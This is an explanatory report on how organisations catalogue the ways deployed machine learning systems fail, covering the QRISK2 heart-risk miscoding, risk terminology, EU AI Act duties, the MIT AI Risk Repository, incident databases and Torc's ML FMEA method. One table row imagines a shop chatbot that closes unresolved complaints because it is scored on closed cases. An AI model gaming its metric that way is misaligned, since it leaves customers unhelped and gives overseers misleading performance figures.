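# How organisations list the ways a deployed machine learning system can fail

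## What counts as an operational risk, and who does the listing

A deployed machine learning system is a trained model in real use, together with the data feeds, software, settings and people around it. An operational risk is one that arises from running such a system, and it can come from the data, the software, the users or the staff as easily as from the model. Organisations try to write these risks down before a system goes live, and most keep adding to the list while it runs. Every list leaves something out, and how much it omits and who finds the rest depend a good deal on where the people who wrote it started and what they could examine.

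QRISK2, a heart risk calculator that British family doctors use, is a convenient example because it is simple and it went wrong. It is a formula, fitted to data on past patients, that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. It is barely machine learning by present standards, but it has all the layers of a larger system. Doctors could use it on the web or inside SystmOne, record-keeping software made by the company TPP, where it could take its inputs straight from the patient's record. Medical records store much of their content as codes, so TPP's software had to translate those codes into the formula's inputs. According to NHS England (2017), TPP found an error in this translation in April 2016 and fixed it that June.

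### The layers of a deployed system

| Layer | In the risk calculator | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Blood pressure, smoking status and diagnoses in the record | The record still shows a patient as a smoker ten years after quitting |
| Model | The fitted formula | Heart disease has become rarer since the makers fitted the formula, so scores run too high |
| Serving software | The program that fetches the record, translates its codes, runs the formula and displays the score | The program translates a code wrongly and the formula works from a false medical history |
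| Settings and prompts | The score above which the software flags a patient | Treatment guidance changes and nobody updates the threshold |
| Users | Doctors and practice staff | A doctor reads a ten-year risk as a lifetime risk |
| Organisation | The practice, TPP and the health service | Each assumes that another has checked the calculator after an update |

Of these six failures, only the one in the serving software actually happened; the rest are illustrations. QRISK2 has no prompts, but in a system built on a language model, the model's standing instructions belong on the same layer as the threshold because staff can change either without retraining.

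Lists drawn up by engineers tend to have few entries in the lower rows. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give a reason to take the user row seriously. They followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. Reports on 12 of the recalled devices described usage problems, meaning that somebody had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Reports on 11 described software problems, and reports on 10 described wrong or unexpected output. These counts do not rank the causes of recalls, because they are close and one device can have several kinds of problem, but they do show that usage problems were at least as common as software problems among the recalled devices.

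### Error, fault, failure, hazard, risk

Engineers have precise terms for what happened at TPP. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes definitions from a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE standard and warns that their meanings vary between standards.

Under these definitions, an error is a wrong state of the system or a human action that produces a wrong result. In this case, somebody presumably matched a code to the wrong item. A fault is the resulting defect in the software, here the bad entry in the mapping. A failure occurs when the system cannot do its job within the specified limits, so each wrong score was a failure.

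A fault can exist for years and cause failures only under some conditions. A health service letter to practices, published in the doctors' magazine Pulse, said that scores since 2009 may have been wrong if the calculator took its inputs from the patient record. If a doctor cleared the form and typed everything in by hand, the score was right. A tester who always typed in the inputs would therefore have missed the fault. Scoring the same patients both ways and comparing the results could have exposed it.

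A failure mode is a particular way in which a system, or a part of it, can fail to do what it should. For example, a list of failure modes might include "gives a wrong score when it takes its inputs from the record". Coverage is the share of a system's real failure modes that a list, test or monitor includes. If TPP's checks before 2016 did not include this failure mode, their coverage was incomplete.

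A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm or loss. The hazard here was a wrong score in a patient's record, where a doctor might rely on it. The MHRA (2016), the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, reported that scores may have been too high or too low. A patient whose score was too low might miss a treatment that would have helped, and one whose score was too high might take a drug for little benefit.

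A risk is a hazard weighed by the likelihood and severity of its harm. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the number affected in its title, while the MHRA judged the overall risk to those patients to be low. Both can be true because many small errors in a ten-year estimate may change few treatments. But a judgement about the whole group is little guide to the risk for a patient whose score was far off. For this reason, risk assessors usually record likelihood and severity separately. In a worked example about biased text from a language model, Khlaaf grades the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", defined as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

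A system can also be hazardous without failing. Khlaaf's main criticism of AI developers is that they treat a system as safe once it does what they intended, whereas safety engineers ask what harm it can do while meeting its specification. For example, a correct QRISK2 score can mislead a doctor who applies it to a kind of patient the formula's makers did not have in mind. One way to make that limit visible is an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions a system is meant for. Because hazards can exist without failures, a list of failure modes and a list of hazards for the same system will differ in length and in what they omit, and their totals are not comparable.

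### Where a list can start

The most obvious way to start is to take each part of the system in turn and ask how it can go wrong. An analyst who did this patiently for SystmOne would have reached the code mapping and asked what happens if an entry is wrong. The approach is weak at finding harms that arise when every part works, whether from how the parts combine or from how people use the system.

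Another analyst might start with the harms to be avoided and work backwards to their causes. A high-risk patient could go untreated because the score was wrong, because nobody read a correct score, or because the patient never came in. This approach catches causes that an inspection of parts would miss, although the analyst may stop at "wrong score" without checking the mapping table.

What goes on the list then depends on whose harms count. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) found that older lists of software risks focused almost entirely on the organisation that builds the software. One list of twelve risks had a single item on the effect on users, society or the environment, and another of sixty-four had two items on users. International standards allow either emphasis. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk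 Management*, contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The QRISK2 fault counts as a risk under both definitions, because patients missed treatments or took them needlessly and the health service faced extra costs. NHS England offered practices £6.50 per affected patient towards reassessment, which would come to about £1.75 million if all 270,000 needed it.

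The third place to start is the record of failures that have already happened. Since 2016, anyone listing the ways a medical calculator can fail has had a reason to include code mapping. Past incidents are hard to dismiss as far-fetched, but the records are patchy. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 review of 691 such devices, found 489 adverse events in just 36 of them. The other 655 may have worked well, or their users may not have reported problems.

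The reports that do exist can mislead about causes. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 adverse event reports in the FDA's public database. The database labels 231 of them as malfunctions, but many resulted from user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. These reports don't help an analyst count broken devices, but they are useful for listing operational risks if the analyst reads the narrative and ignores the label.

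These starting points combine well. Tan and colleagues began their list with harms to safety, harms to the environment and harms through discrimination, then added risks from the software literature and from research on machine learning. They added the risks of misapplication and of weak control over a running system only when they drew on news of real incidents and their own professional experience. Both risks concern what people do with a system once they have it.

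### Who looks, and what they can see

Four groups do most of the listing, and their incentives differ as much as their access.

Internal reviewers work for the organisation that builds or runs the system and carry out the release review, the checks made before a new version goes live. Only they have routine access to all of the code, training data, settings and complaints inbox. TPP itself identified the mapping fault, about seven years after the first scores it may have affected. Internal reviewers have good reason to avoid a public failure, but their colleagues are waiting to ship, and a serious finding late in the schedule is unwelcome.

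Outside testers, who neither built the system nor sell it, may be academics, a regulator's laboratory, or a hospital checking a product on its own patients. A hospital can follow patients and see who fell ill, which the manufacturer often can't do. Academics have a professional interest in finding striking failures, and a confirmation that a product works as advertised is harder to publish. Outside testers lack information to start from. In the review of 691 FDA-cleared devices, manufacturers reported potential health risks for only 42 and gave no safety assessment results for 496. Tan and colleagues add that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a vulnerable group fares worse when nobody has collected the demographic data.

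Monitoring vendors sell software that tracks a deployed model's inputs, outputs and performance. It covers every case the model handles, which no tester does, and it is good at detecting drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make the outputs worse. It would probably not have helped with QRISK2, because a mapping that is wrong from the first day produces no change, and a monitor that uses the first months of live data as its baseline will treat the wrong scores as normal. Vendors also gain from finding problems their product can display, but not from telling a customer that the real weakness is staff training. Ziosi and colleagues assign each unsolved problem in the field to the people best placed to work on it. They name developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and third-party evaluators, but not monitoring vendors.

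Security-style auditors ask what an adversary could reach and do. They write threat models (descriptions of who might attack, by what route and for what purpose), read code and attempt attacks. For the risk calculator, they would want to know who can alter a record and whether a stolen password is enough to change a thousand scores. Their reputation depends on getting in, so they look hard, within the limits the client has set. Khlaaf, whose paper was published under the name of the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that threat modelling was built to protect a system from its surroundings, which is security, and not to protect the surroundings from the system, which is safety. An auditor reading TPP's code might have found the bad mapping by chance, but a threat model would not have pointed to it, because no attacker put it there.

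Doctors and patients belong to none of these four groups. They are the people most likely to learn of a wrong result early, but their reports reach a list only if one of the groups collects them.

### Why organisations make lists, and what EU law asks

Organisations list risks partly for practical reasons. A team needs to know what to test and monitor for, and if it has money for only five fixes, it needs to know which five matter most. Ziosi and colleagues collect the standard reasons from the risk management literature: ranking the work, tracking whether it was done, preventing serious incidents, informing internal decisions, giving assurance to others and complying with regulation. But in their work on general-purpose AI, they find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

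In the European Union, listing risks is becoming a legal duty for providers of some systems. The AI Act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires a risk management system that runs through the whole life of the product. The provider, roughly the company that puts the product on the market under its own name, must first identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it for its intended purpose. The provider must then evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, evaluate any others found in data from actual use, and adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

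*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's text, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, but does not define a reasonably foreseeable risk. Bad code mappings, as a general type, should surely qualify, since translating between coding schemes is routine work that routinely goes wrong. Whether a provider must foresee the particular wrong entry is a separate question. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. That includes most of the upper rows of the table above, but largely excludes a practice in which nobody has the job of checking the calculator.

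*Article 72*, in the same European Commission text, requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. The monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on that plan, with a voluntary template.

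These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 9, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The requirements will apply to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and credit from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. The National Law Review counts medical devices in the product group, so a hospital risk score sold as a medical device would normally get the later date.

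The amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 72, which requires monitoring after sale, is in Chapter IX, so it formally keeps its original date of August 2026. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed sections, so it is hard to see who would have to comply before those rules apply.

Under the amended transition rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

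## Starting from a published list: the MIT AI Risk Repository

An organisation could reasonably start its list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a free online database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The repository gathers dozens of lists of AI risks that researchers, governments and companies have published.

### How the compilers built it

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected other people's lists of AI risks and extracted the individual risks. In April 2024 they searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a database of academic papers, for documents whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "hazard". The search returned 17,288 records.

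Two of the team screened these with software that learns from a reviewer's decisions which records to show next. One of their rules was to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. When they reached that point, they had found only three of the four key papers they were using to check the screening. The software had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down. When they switched to a different screening model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. Without this check, they might well have stopped too early and not known it.

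The researchers then followed citations in both directions and asked experts what was missing. They left out documents about a single industry, a single location or a single type of risk. That kept the job manageable, but a hospital or a bank might have found the excluded lists more useful than the included ones.

Five people copied the risks from the documents in their original wording and recorded the page numbers. Each entry is therefore a category from one author's classification, which can be as broad as "diffusion of responsibility" or as narrow as "noisy training data", and a risk that ten authors listed can appear ten times. The first version, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents, and the latest has 1,725 from 74. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added about 600 entries in April 2025 and another nine added about 200 that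 December. The total depends heavily on how finely each author divided the subject, so the increase is not a count of new dangers.

The compilers sort the entries in two ways. The first is by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each of these has an "other" option for unclear cases. The latest version attributes 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. It classes 35% as intended and 35% as unintended, and places 62% after deployment and 13% before.

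The second is by domain, meaning the type of hazard or harm. The compilers started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They tried to sort the entries into its six areas and changed the taxonomy where entries did not fit. They ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains, which cover 87% of the entries.

The repository's labels are too coarse to have led anyone to the table of medical codes behind the QRISK2 fault. A person made the mistake, nobody intended it, and the wrong scores appeared once the tool was in use, so the fault's causal labels are human, unintentional and post-deployment. Its subdomain would probably be "lack of capability or robustness".

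### How much one expert list covers

Slattery and colleagues counted how many of the 24 subdomains each source document touches on. The average is 8, and the range is 1 to 20. In the first version, the average was about 7 of 23 and the maximum was 16. A team that picked one of these documents at random would, on average, find nothing on two thirds of the subdomains.

Even that figure overstates how much the documents cover, because one entry about leaked data is enough for a document to count as covering privacy, however many kinds of leak it omits. The 24 subdomains also include only subjects that appear in at least one document, and adding any subject they all missed would lower every document's share. Some documents set out to cover only part of the field, such as catastrophic risks, so a low share is not always an oversight.

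The repository's categories also change. The first version had no subdomain for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The compilers have since added one, but only 7% of the documents cover it. Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, quote a United Nations advisory body that called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand", but the researchers still think a good general taxonomy is worth having.

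### Trying the list on a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online appliance shop is about to launch a chatbot that runs on another company's language model. It answers questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to £50. The shop's staff go through the repository's seven domains and try to turn each into something they can test.

| Domain | A failure mode the shop can test for | What stays too general |
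|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | It resolves fewer requests from customers who write in dialect | Very little |
| Privacy and security | It gives a customer's address to anyone who quotes the order number | Very little |
| Misinformation | It promises a refund that the shop's policy excludes | Loss of "consensus reality" |
| Malicious actors and misuse | It refunds an item that the customer never sent back | Disinformation and surveillance at scale |
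| Human-computer interaction | It offers no way to reach a person when it cannot help | People losing the ability to shape their own lives |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | None | Nearly all of it, from concentration of power to governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | It closes unresolved complaints because the shop scores it on closed cases | "Lack of capability or robustness", until somebody names the conditions |

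The dialect entry is easy to turn into a test. Tan and colleagues point out that a chatbot of this kind needs more than a high success rate on held-out test data, because it must also handle misspellings, varied grammar and different dialects. The shop could take 200 past requests, rewrite them in the dialects its customers use, and compare how many the chatbot resolves. Tan and colleagues also note that customers who can choose a human agent may be less likely to be misunderstood. The dialect failure therefore gets worse if the chatbot also offers no way to reach a person. However, the repository lists these risks as separate entries in separate domains and does not record how risks interact.

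The sixth domain gives the shop almost nothing to test. Some of the call centre staff may well lose their jobs because of the chatbot, which is a serious matter for the managers to weigh before buying it, but testing the chatbot's answers won't show whether that will happen.

"Lack of capability or robustness" is the most frustrating entry, because most ordinary breakdowns belong there. The repository defines it as failure to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. For this shop, order data might arrive six hours late, the chatbot might quote the old returns policy after it changed on Monday, or the payment service might time out and the chatbot might issue the refund twice. All of these fit the entry, but someone would have to think of them before they could put them there. Failures of incoming data, serving software and settings each had a row in the table of QRISK2's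 layers, but here they mostly fall into this one subdomain.

Roughly half of the 24 subdomains give the shop something to test. The staff worked out the specifics of each test from what they knew about their own refund rules, logins and customers. The list was somewhat useful as a reminder, since engineers busy with late order data might not have thought about dialects.

Some ready-made lists are closer to the shop's problem. One of the documents added to the repository in December 2025 is a report on public chatbots by Stanley and Lettie of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They drew their risks from 135 real incidents and linked them to countermeasures. The US standards agency NIST has published a profile for generative AI to accompany its general risk management framework. Ziosi and colleagues note that the profile treats human behaviour, including misuse and unsafe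 repurposing, as a critical source of risk, while many frontier AI companies concentrate on what the model can do. Under NIST's general framework, an organisation should also write down why it is developing the system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. If the shop does this first and records that the chatbot may discuss refunds but not electrical repairs, it can test for "unsafe use" by asking the chatbot how to rewire an oven.

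### Lists made from events

Most of the repository's entries are things that authors think could happen. The AI Incident Database is instead a public collection of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and the guidance is to submit when in doubt. Volunteer editors accept or reject each report under a set of rules that grows as new kinds of case come in, and they group reports of the same event. By January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports.

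The rules exclude a good deal. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of "issues" that did not meet the criteria for an incident. If a researcher showed that the shop's chatbot could be talked into false refunds, but nobody had yet done it for gain, the report would probably have joined that backlog. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a review of more than 750 incidents found ambiguities built into the task of indexing them. A chatbot that misquotes a policy to a thousand customers could be counted as one incident or a thousand, so totals depend partly on editorial choices.

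A bigger problem is that some failures never reach the editors. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a broken kettle is out of warranty. For this to be recorded as an incident, the customer must notice that the answer is wrong, blame the software, and complain somewhere public, and somebody must submit the story. Most people would probably believe the chatbot and buy another kettle. The wrong QRISK2 scores may have gone unnoticed for years, even though doctors were looking at them.

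The shop's own staff may know about the kettle, but Abercrombie and colleagues observe that developers and deployers have little incentive to report incidents. Ziosi and colleagues say that databases built on voluntary reports are skewed towards events that attract attention, which may not be the most likely or the most severe. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes that US policymakers combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. A legal duty would help with incidents that companies know about and keep quiet, but it would help much less with the kettle if nobody at the shop noticed either.

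Despite these gaps, incident records can be used to correct experts' lists of risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the incident database with an earlier version of the MIT repository and with the risks that developers list in model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. They used a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the same seven domains. Malicious use made up 22% of incidents, 17% of the repository's risks and only 4% of the developers' risks. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the repository's risks but only 4% of incidents.

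Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for fraud and misinformation. That is probably right about developers, where the gap is large. The smaller gap for researchers is harder to interpret, because the news is more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than a chatbot that misunderstands dialect. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that slow social harms are less likely to make the news. The percentages are a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is, but the shop can still learn from the incidents that people use AI for fraud and that its engineers may well have left this off their list.

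Incidents also show how a harm came about. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts incidents into six mechanisms, including failures of human oversight and "integration harm", and warns that measures aimed only at the model could neglect both. Those two correspond roughly to the user and organisation layers of a deployed system.

### Khlaaf's objection, and what the compilers intended

In 2023, before the repository existed, Khlaaf criticised a 2021 list of harms by Weidinger and colleagues, which belongs to the same line of work as the taxonomy that the MIT compilers later adapted. Khlaaf argues that such collections do not show how the harms apply to a particular system, what their consequences would be, how likely they are, or how to find them.

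Khlaaf's own template includes detail that the repository lacks. One example entry concerns a program that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups of patients, and the trigger is using the program on non-white skin. The possible effect is that the program misses a cancer or calls it benign. The entry also names the user, the source of the problem and the characteristic at stake, and rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable. The repository's nearest subdomain, "unequal performance across groups", is correct but does not specify which groups to test or what to look for.

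The chatbot exercise supports most of Khlaaf's criticism, and the compilers concede much of it. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. They have also not tested whether independent users would put a new risk in the same category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project behind the repository, has since surveyed experts on which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm. That helps a government decide what to worry about, but an expert's view of fraud in general is of little use in assessing one shop's refunds.

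The objection applies less to the uses that the compilers mostly describe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents the repository as an overview, a common frame of reference and a resource for developing research, audits and policy. Peter Slattery, the lead author, told VentureBeat (*MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*) that the repository could be a foundation for "more specific work", and left the question of which risks matter to which organisations for a later phase. The compilers also advise anyone with a narrow application, such as medical diagnosis, to consider the specialised lists that the repository excludes.

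Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment", and that organisations show due diligence by documenting how they address each one. The claim to ensure comprehensive consideration is too strong, because the list's makers are still adding to it. Whether the documentation shows due diligence depends on what people write. In 52,983 of the 64,116 model cards that Rao and colleagues found with a section on risks, the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. These cards come from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, so a company facing an audit would presumably do better.

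## Going through the pipeline step by step: failure mode and effects analysis at Torc

The appliance shop's staff had to supply the details of every test themselves. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a much older way of getting such details from the people who know them. A team goes through a product or a process part by part and records how each part can fail, why, and with what effect.

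Perreault and Gallegos (2026), in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, trace the method to a US military procedure from 1949. Makers of cars, medical devices and consumer goods have since adopted it. Dozens of standards and handbooks now explain it, but Perreault and Gallegos find its logic has hardly changed.

### How the analysis works

The team chooses a system and lists what each part is supposed to do. For each function, they ask how it could fail, what the user would experience, and what could cause the failure. They also write down any existing checks that prevent the cause or would reveal the failure in time.

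The team then gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence how likely the cause is, and detection how hard the problem is to catch. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number. Starting with the failures that have the highest numbers, the team changes the design and rescores the failures until every number is below a threshold it set in advance.

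Perreault and Gallegos reproduce four rows from the files of an unnamed medical device maker to show how the method goes wrong. One row covers a feature that steadies a moving image. The failure mode was that the processor could not keep up with the algorithm, and the effect was a system crash, with a severity of 8. The team listed inefficient code as the cause and gave it an occurrence score of 5. They had no way to prevent the failure, but they planned to test the system on extreme images and were confident enough in that test to give detection a 1, the best possible score. Multiplying the scores gave 8 × 5 × 1 = 40, which was low enough to accept. The tests proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the product in a later release.

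The team had listed the relevant failure but dropped it during scoring, so a more complete list would not have helped.

### Torc's eleven steps

Engineers can apply FMEA to a product's parts or to the process of making it. Factories often use the process version on their production lines, and Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, applied it to machine learning. In 2025, six specialists from Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, including Schmitt and Seifert, published the method with a partly completed template in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They had found that safety standards for autonomous vehicles require developers to analyse how they train a model but barely explain how to do this analysis.

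Examining the process makes sense because nobody can say what each of a neural network's millions of internal numbers is for. People know what they are trying to achieve when they collect data or choose an algorithm, and they can say how it might go wrong. The presenters at Torc's public webinar, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), summed up the idea as a quality process producing a quality model.

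Their pipeline has eleven steps:

1. Collect data requests, which means deciding what data the model needs
2. Collect the data
3. Ingest the data, or bring it together in one place
4. Validate the data
5. Preprocess the data
6. Train the model
7. Tune the model
8. Analyse the model
9. Deploy the model
10. Validate the model
11. Analyse feedback from use

Torc validates the model after deployment, which here means moving it from the cloud to the truck's own processor. That processor has much less memory, so engineers have to reshape the model to fit and then check again that it works before it goes on the road.

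The template links each step to failure modes, each failure mode to possible causes, and each cause to a recommended practice. For example, one entry under deployment covers a model that keeps learning while in use and learns something wrong that no test has caught. The recommendation is to turn off learning during use. Schmitt and colleagues have filled in the columns for steps, failure modes, causes and practices. The team using the template adds the effect on the vehicle, the three scores, any further action and who is responsible for it. Prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help people think of causes.

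Some of the recommendations don't fit the problems they are meant to address. Turning off learning removes the cause completely, but the paper also recommends automated tuning of the model's settings as a remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm. Tuning would improve that algorithm without replacing it. The webinar gave better advice, which was to train two or three candidates in the same way and compare them. For poorly chosen input features, the paper recommends keeping records of how the data was transformed, which helps someone find the mistake later but doesn't prevent it.

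Schmitt and colleagues also show some confusion between failures and causes. They describe "poor handling of missing values" as a failure in their text, but list it in the template as a cause of the failure "insufficient data preprocessing". Perreault and Gallegos say that practitioners often struggle with this distinction, and they suggest a useful rule that the description of a failure mode must specify which requirement the system does not meet, and how. "Insufficient data preprocessing" does not satisfy this rule, but "more than one in a hundred images has no timestamp" would if the team had set that limit.

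### Three rows for data collection

The failure modes and recommended practices below follow Torc's second step. The causes, effects and scores are illustrative and apply to a model that helps a truck detect other vehicles and judge the state of the road. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the truck | Recommended practice | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
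| The data lacks rare situations | Collection trucks seldom drove at night | It notices a car stopped in its lane too late | Sample varied conditions, including rare events | 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 |
| The data does not match the request | Drivers note road conditions by hand and make mistakes | It drives too slowly on some dry roads | Automate collection and monitor it for anomalies | 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 |
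| The data is out of date | Collection ran late, so the model trained on summer roads and went into use in winter | It cannot follow snow-covered lanes and pulls over | Set limits on season, place and time of day | 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 |

The first row has a poor detection score because the team might test the model on data from the same trucks. The test data would then lack night scenes too, and the model would pass. Torc's template has a separate entry for this under step 10, where the recommended practice is to collect an independent validation dataset.

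A data collection team could fill in the first two columns on its own, but not the third. The severity of a model missing a stopped car depends on how fast the truck is going and whether it has radar that would also detect the car. Torc said in the webinar that severity scores have to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle, and that using the template without a hazard analysis would be a problem.

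### What changed after people used it

When Torc held the webinar in June 2025, the published method was still a concept, but the company had spent several months trying it on a real model. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on further use, with examples from autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

They added two steps to the pipeline. One of them, "Step Zero", comes before any data request and consists of defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system. The original paper mentioned problem definition only as a remedy for incomplete data requests. The hazard analysis that the webinar had described as essential is now part of the method.

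The other new step, now number five, is constructing "ground truth" or reward signals. Ground truth means the correct answers a model learns from, such as outlines people have drawn around the cars in a photograph. Reward signals are the scores given to a system that learns by trial and error. Labelling mistakes are a well-known source of trouble, and the webinar's presenters discussed them at some length. They pointed out that a team whose model fails might ask for more data when the data is fine and the labels are wrong. Yet the original pipeline had no step for making labels, and the paper mentioned cleaning them only as an example under preprocessing.

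The main weakness of going through a process step by step is that if a step is missing from the map, nobody asks how it can fail. Someone at the webinar asked how the method would cover "unknown unknowns". Torc answered that going through each step with a group of experts can bring out problems that nobody had considered, but that the method is only one of many tools. That seems right, although a template with the answers already filled in might discourage people from thinking of new ones.

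The follow-up also introduces new criteria for the three scores, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning, and shows how the completed tables relate to five safety standards. It calls the method "proven". The method's use in several industries shows that teams can work with it, but only a comparison with similar teams working without it would show whether it finds failures they would otherwise have missed.

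### What is wrong with the risk priority number

Torc's 2025 template uses the traditional risk priority number, which has serious mathematical faults. The first two rows of the table above both score 192, although one failure could end in a fatal collision and the other in a late delivery. A team that ranks its work by this number has no reason to fix the more dangerous failure first.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the three scores is a mistake. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they only put things in order. Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, but the scale shows only that it is worse.

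The results are also unevenly spread. Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but multiplying them produces only 120 different numbers, so 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can never occur. No multiple of 11 is possible, and the highest result below 1,000 is 900. In contrast, 24 different combinations give 72.

Small disagreements can also have large and uneven effects. If someone on the truck team raises the severity of the collision from 8 to 9, its number goes from 192 to 216. If someone else raises the severity of the slow driving from 3 to 4, its number goes from 192 to 256, which puts it well above the collision.

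The medical device files contain a worse case. Another row had the same severity and occurrence scores as the image stabiliser, 8 and 5, but the team gave detection a 5 instead of a 1, so the overall score was 200 instead of 40. Perreault and Gallegos point out that this row described what the designers wanted, a system that gives a warning and shuts down when it gets too hot. Normal behaviour scored five times as high as the fault that the company later had to correct, entirely because of how much the team trusted one test.

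According to ReliaMag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a joint handbook from American and German car industry bodies replaced the risk priority number in 2019 because of its mathematical problems. The software company itemis says the replacement, Action Priority, assigns each combination of scores to high, medium or low priority. This avoids multiplying the scores, though somebody still has to choose them. A team that keeps the old number can at least show the three scores beside it and review every high-severity failure, whatever its risk priority number.

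### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf's more basic objection is that FMEA suits hardware but not software. Hardware parts fail at random. Radiation may knock out one component and leave an identical one beside it working, and a manufacturer can measure the average time between failures over many components. Software failures are systematic. The same defect causes trouble whenever the right conditions occur, until someone changes the design. Khlaaf's example is a program in which two threads wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Estimating a random failure rate for such a defect does not help anyone find it.

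Khlaaf also argues that analysing parts separately misses failures of the system as a whole, and that the scale and unpredictability of machine learning models make both problems worse. The objection still applies to much current practice. In *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, Ranjith (2026) says that most companies still analyse these devices with methods meant for hardware, even though AI often fails silently.

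Torc avoids part of this problem by analysing the development process. Systematic faults often enter a system because somebody did one step badly, such as a driver writing down the wrong road conditions or a labeller overlooking a motorcycle. The wrong entry in QRISK2's code mapping probably arose in a similar way, and a team that analysed that step could have anticipated it.

Torc's template might not have helped, however. Its closest entry covers failures from integrating a model into a larger system, and the recommended practice is to set performance thresholds that the model must meet before deployment. The QRISK2 formula was correct, so it could have met those thresholds.

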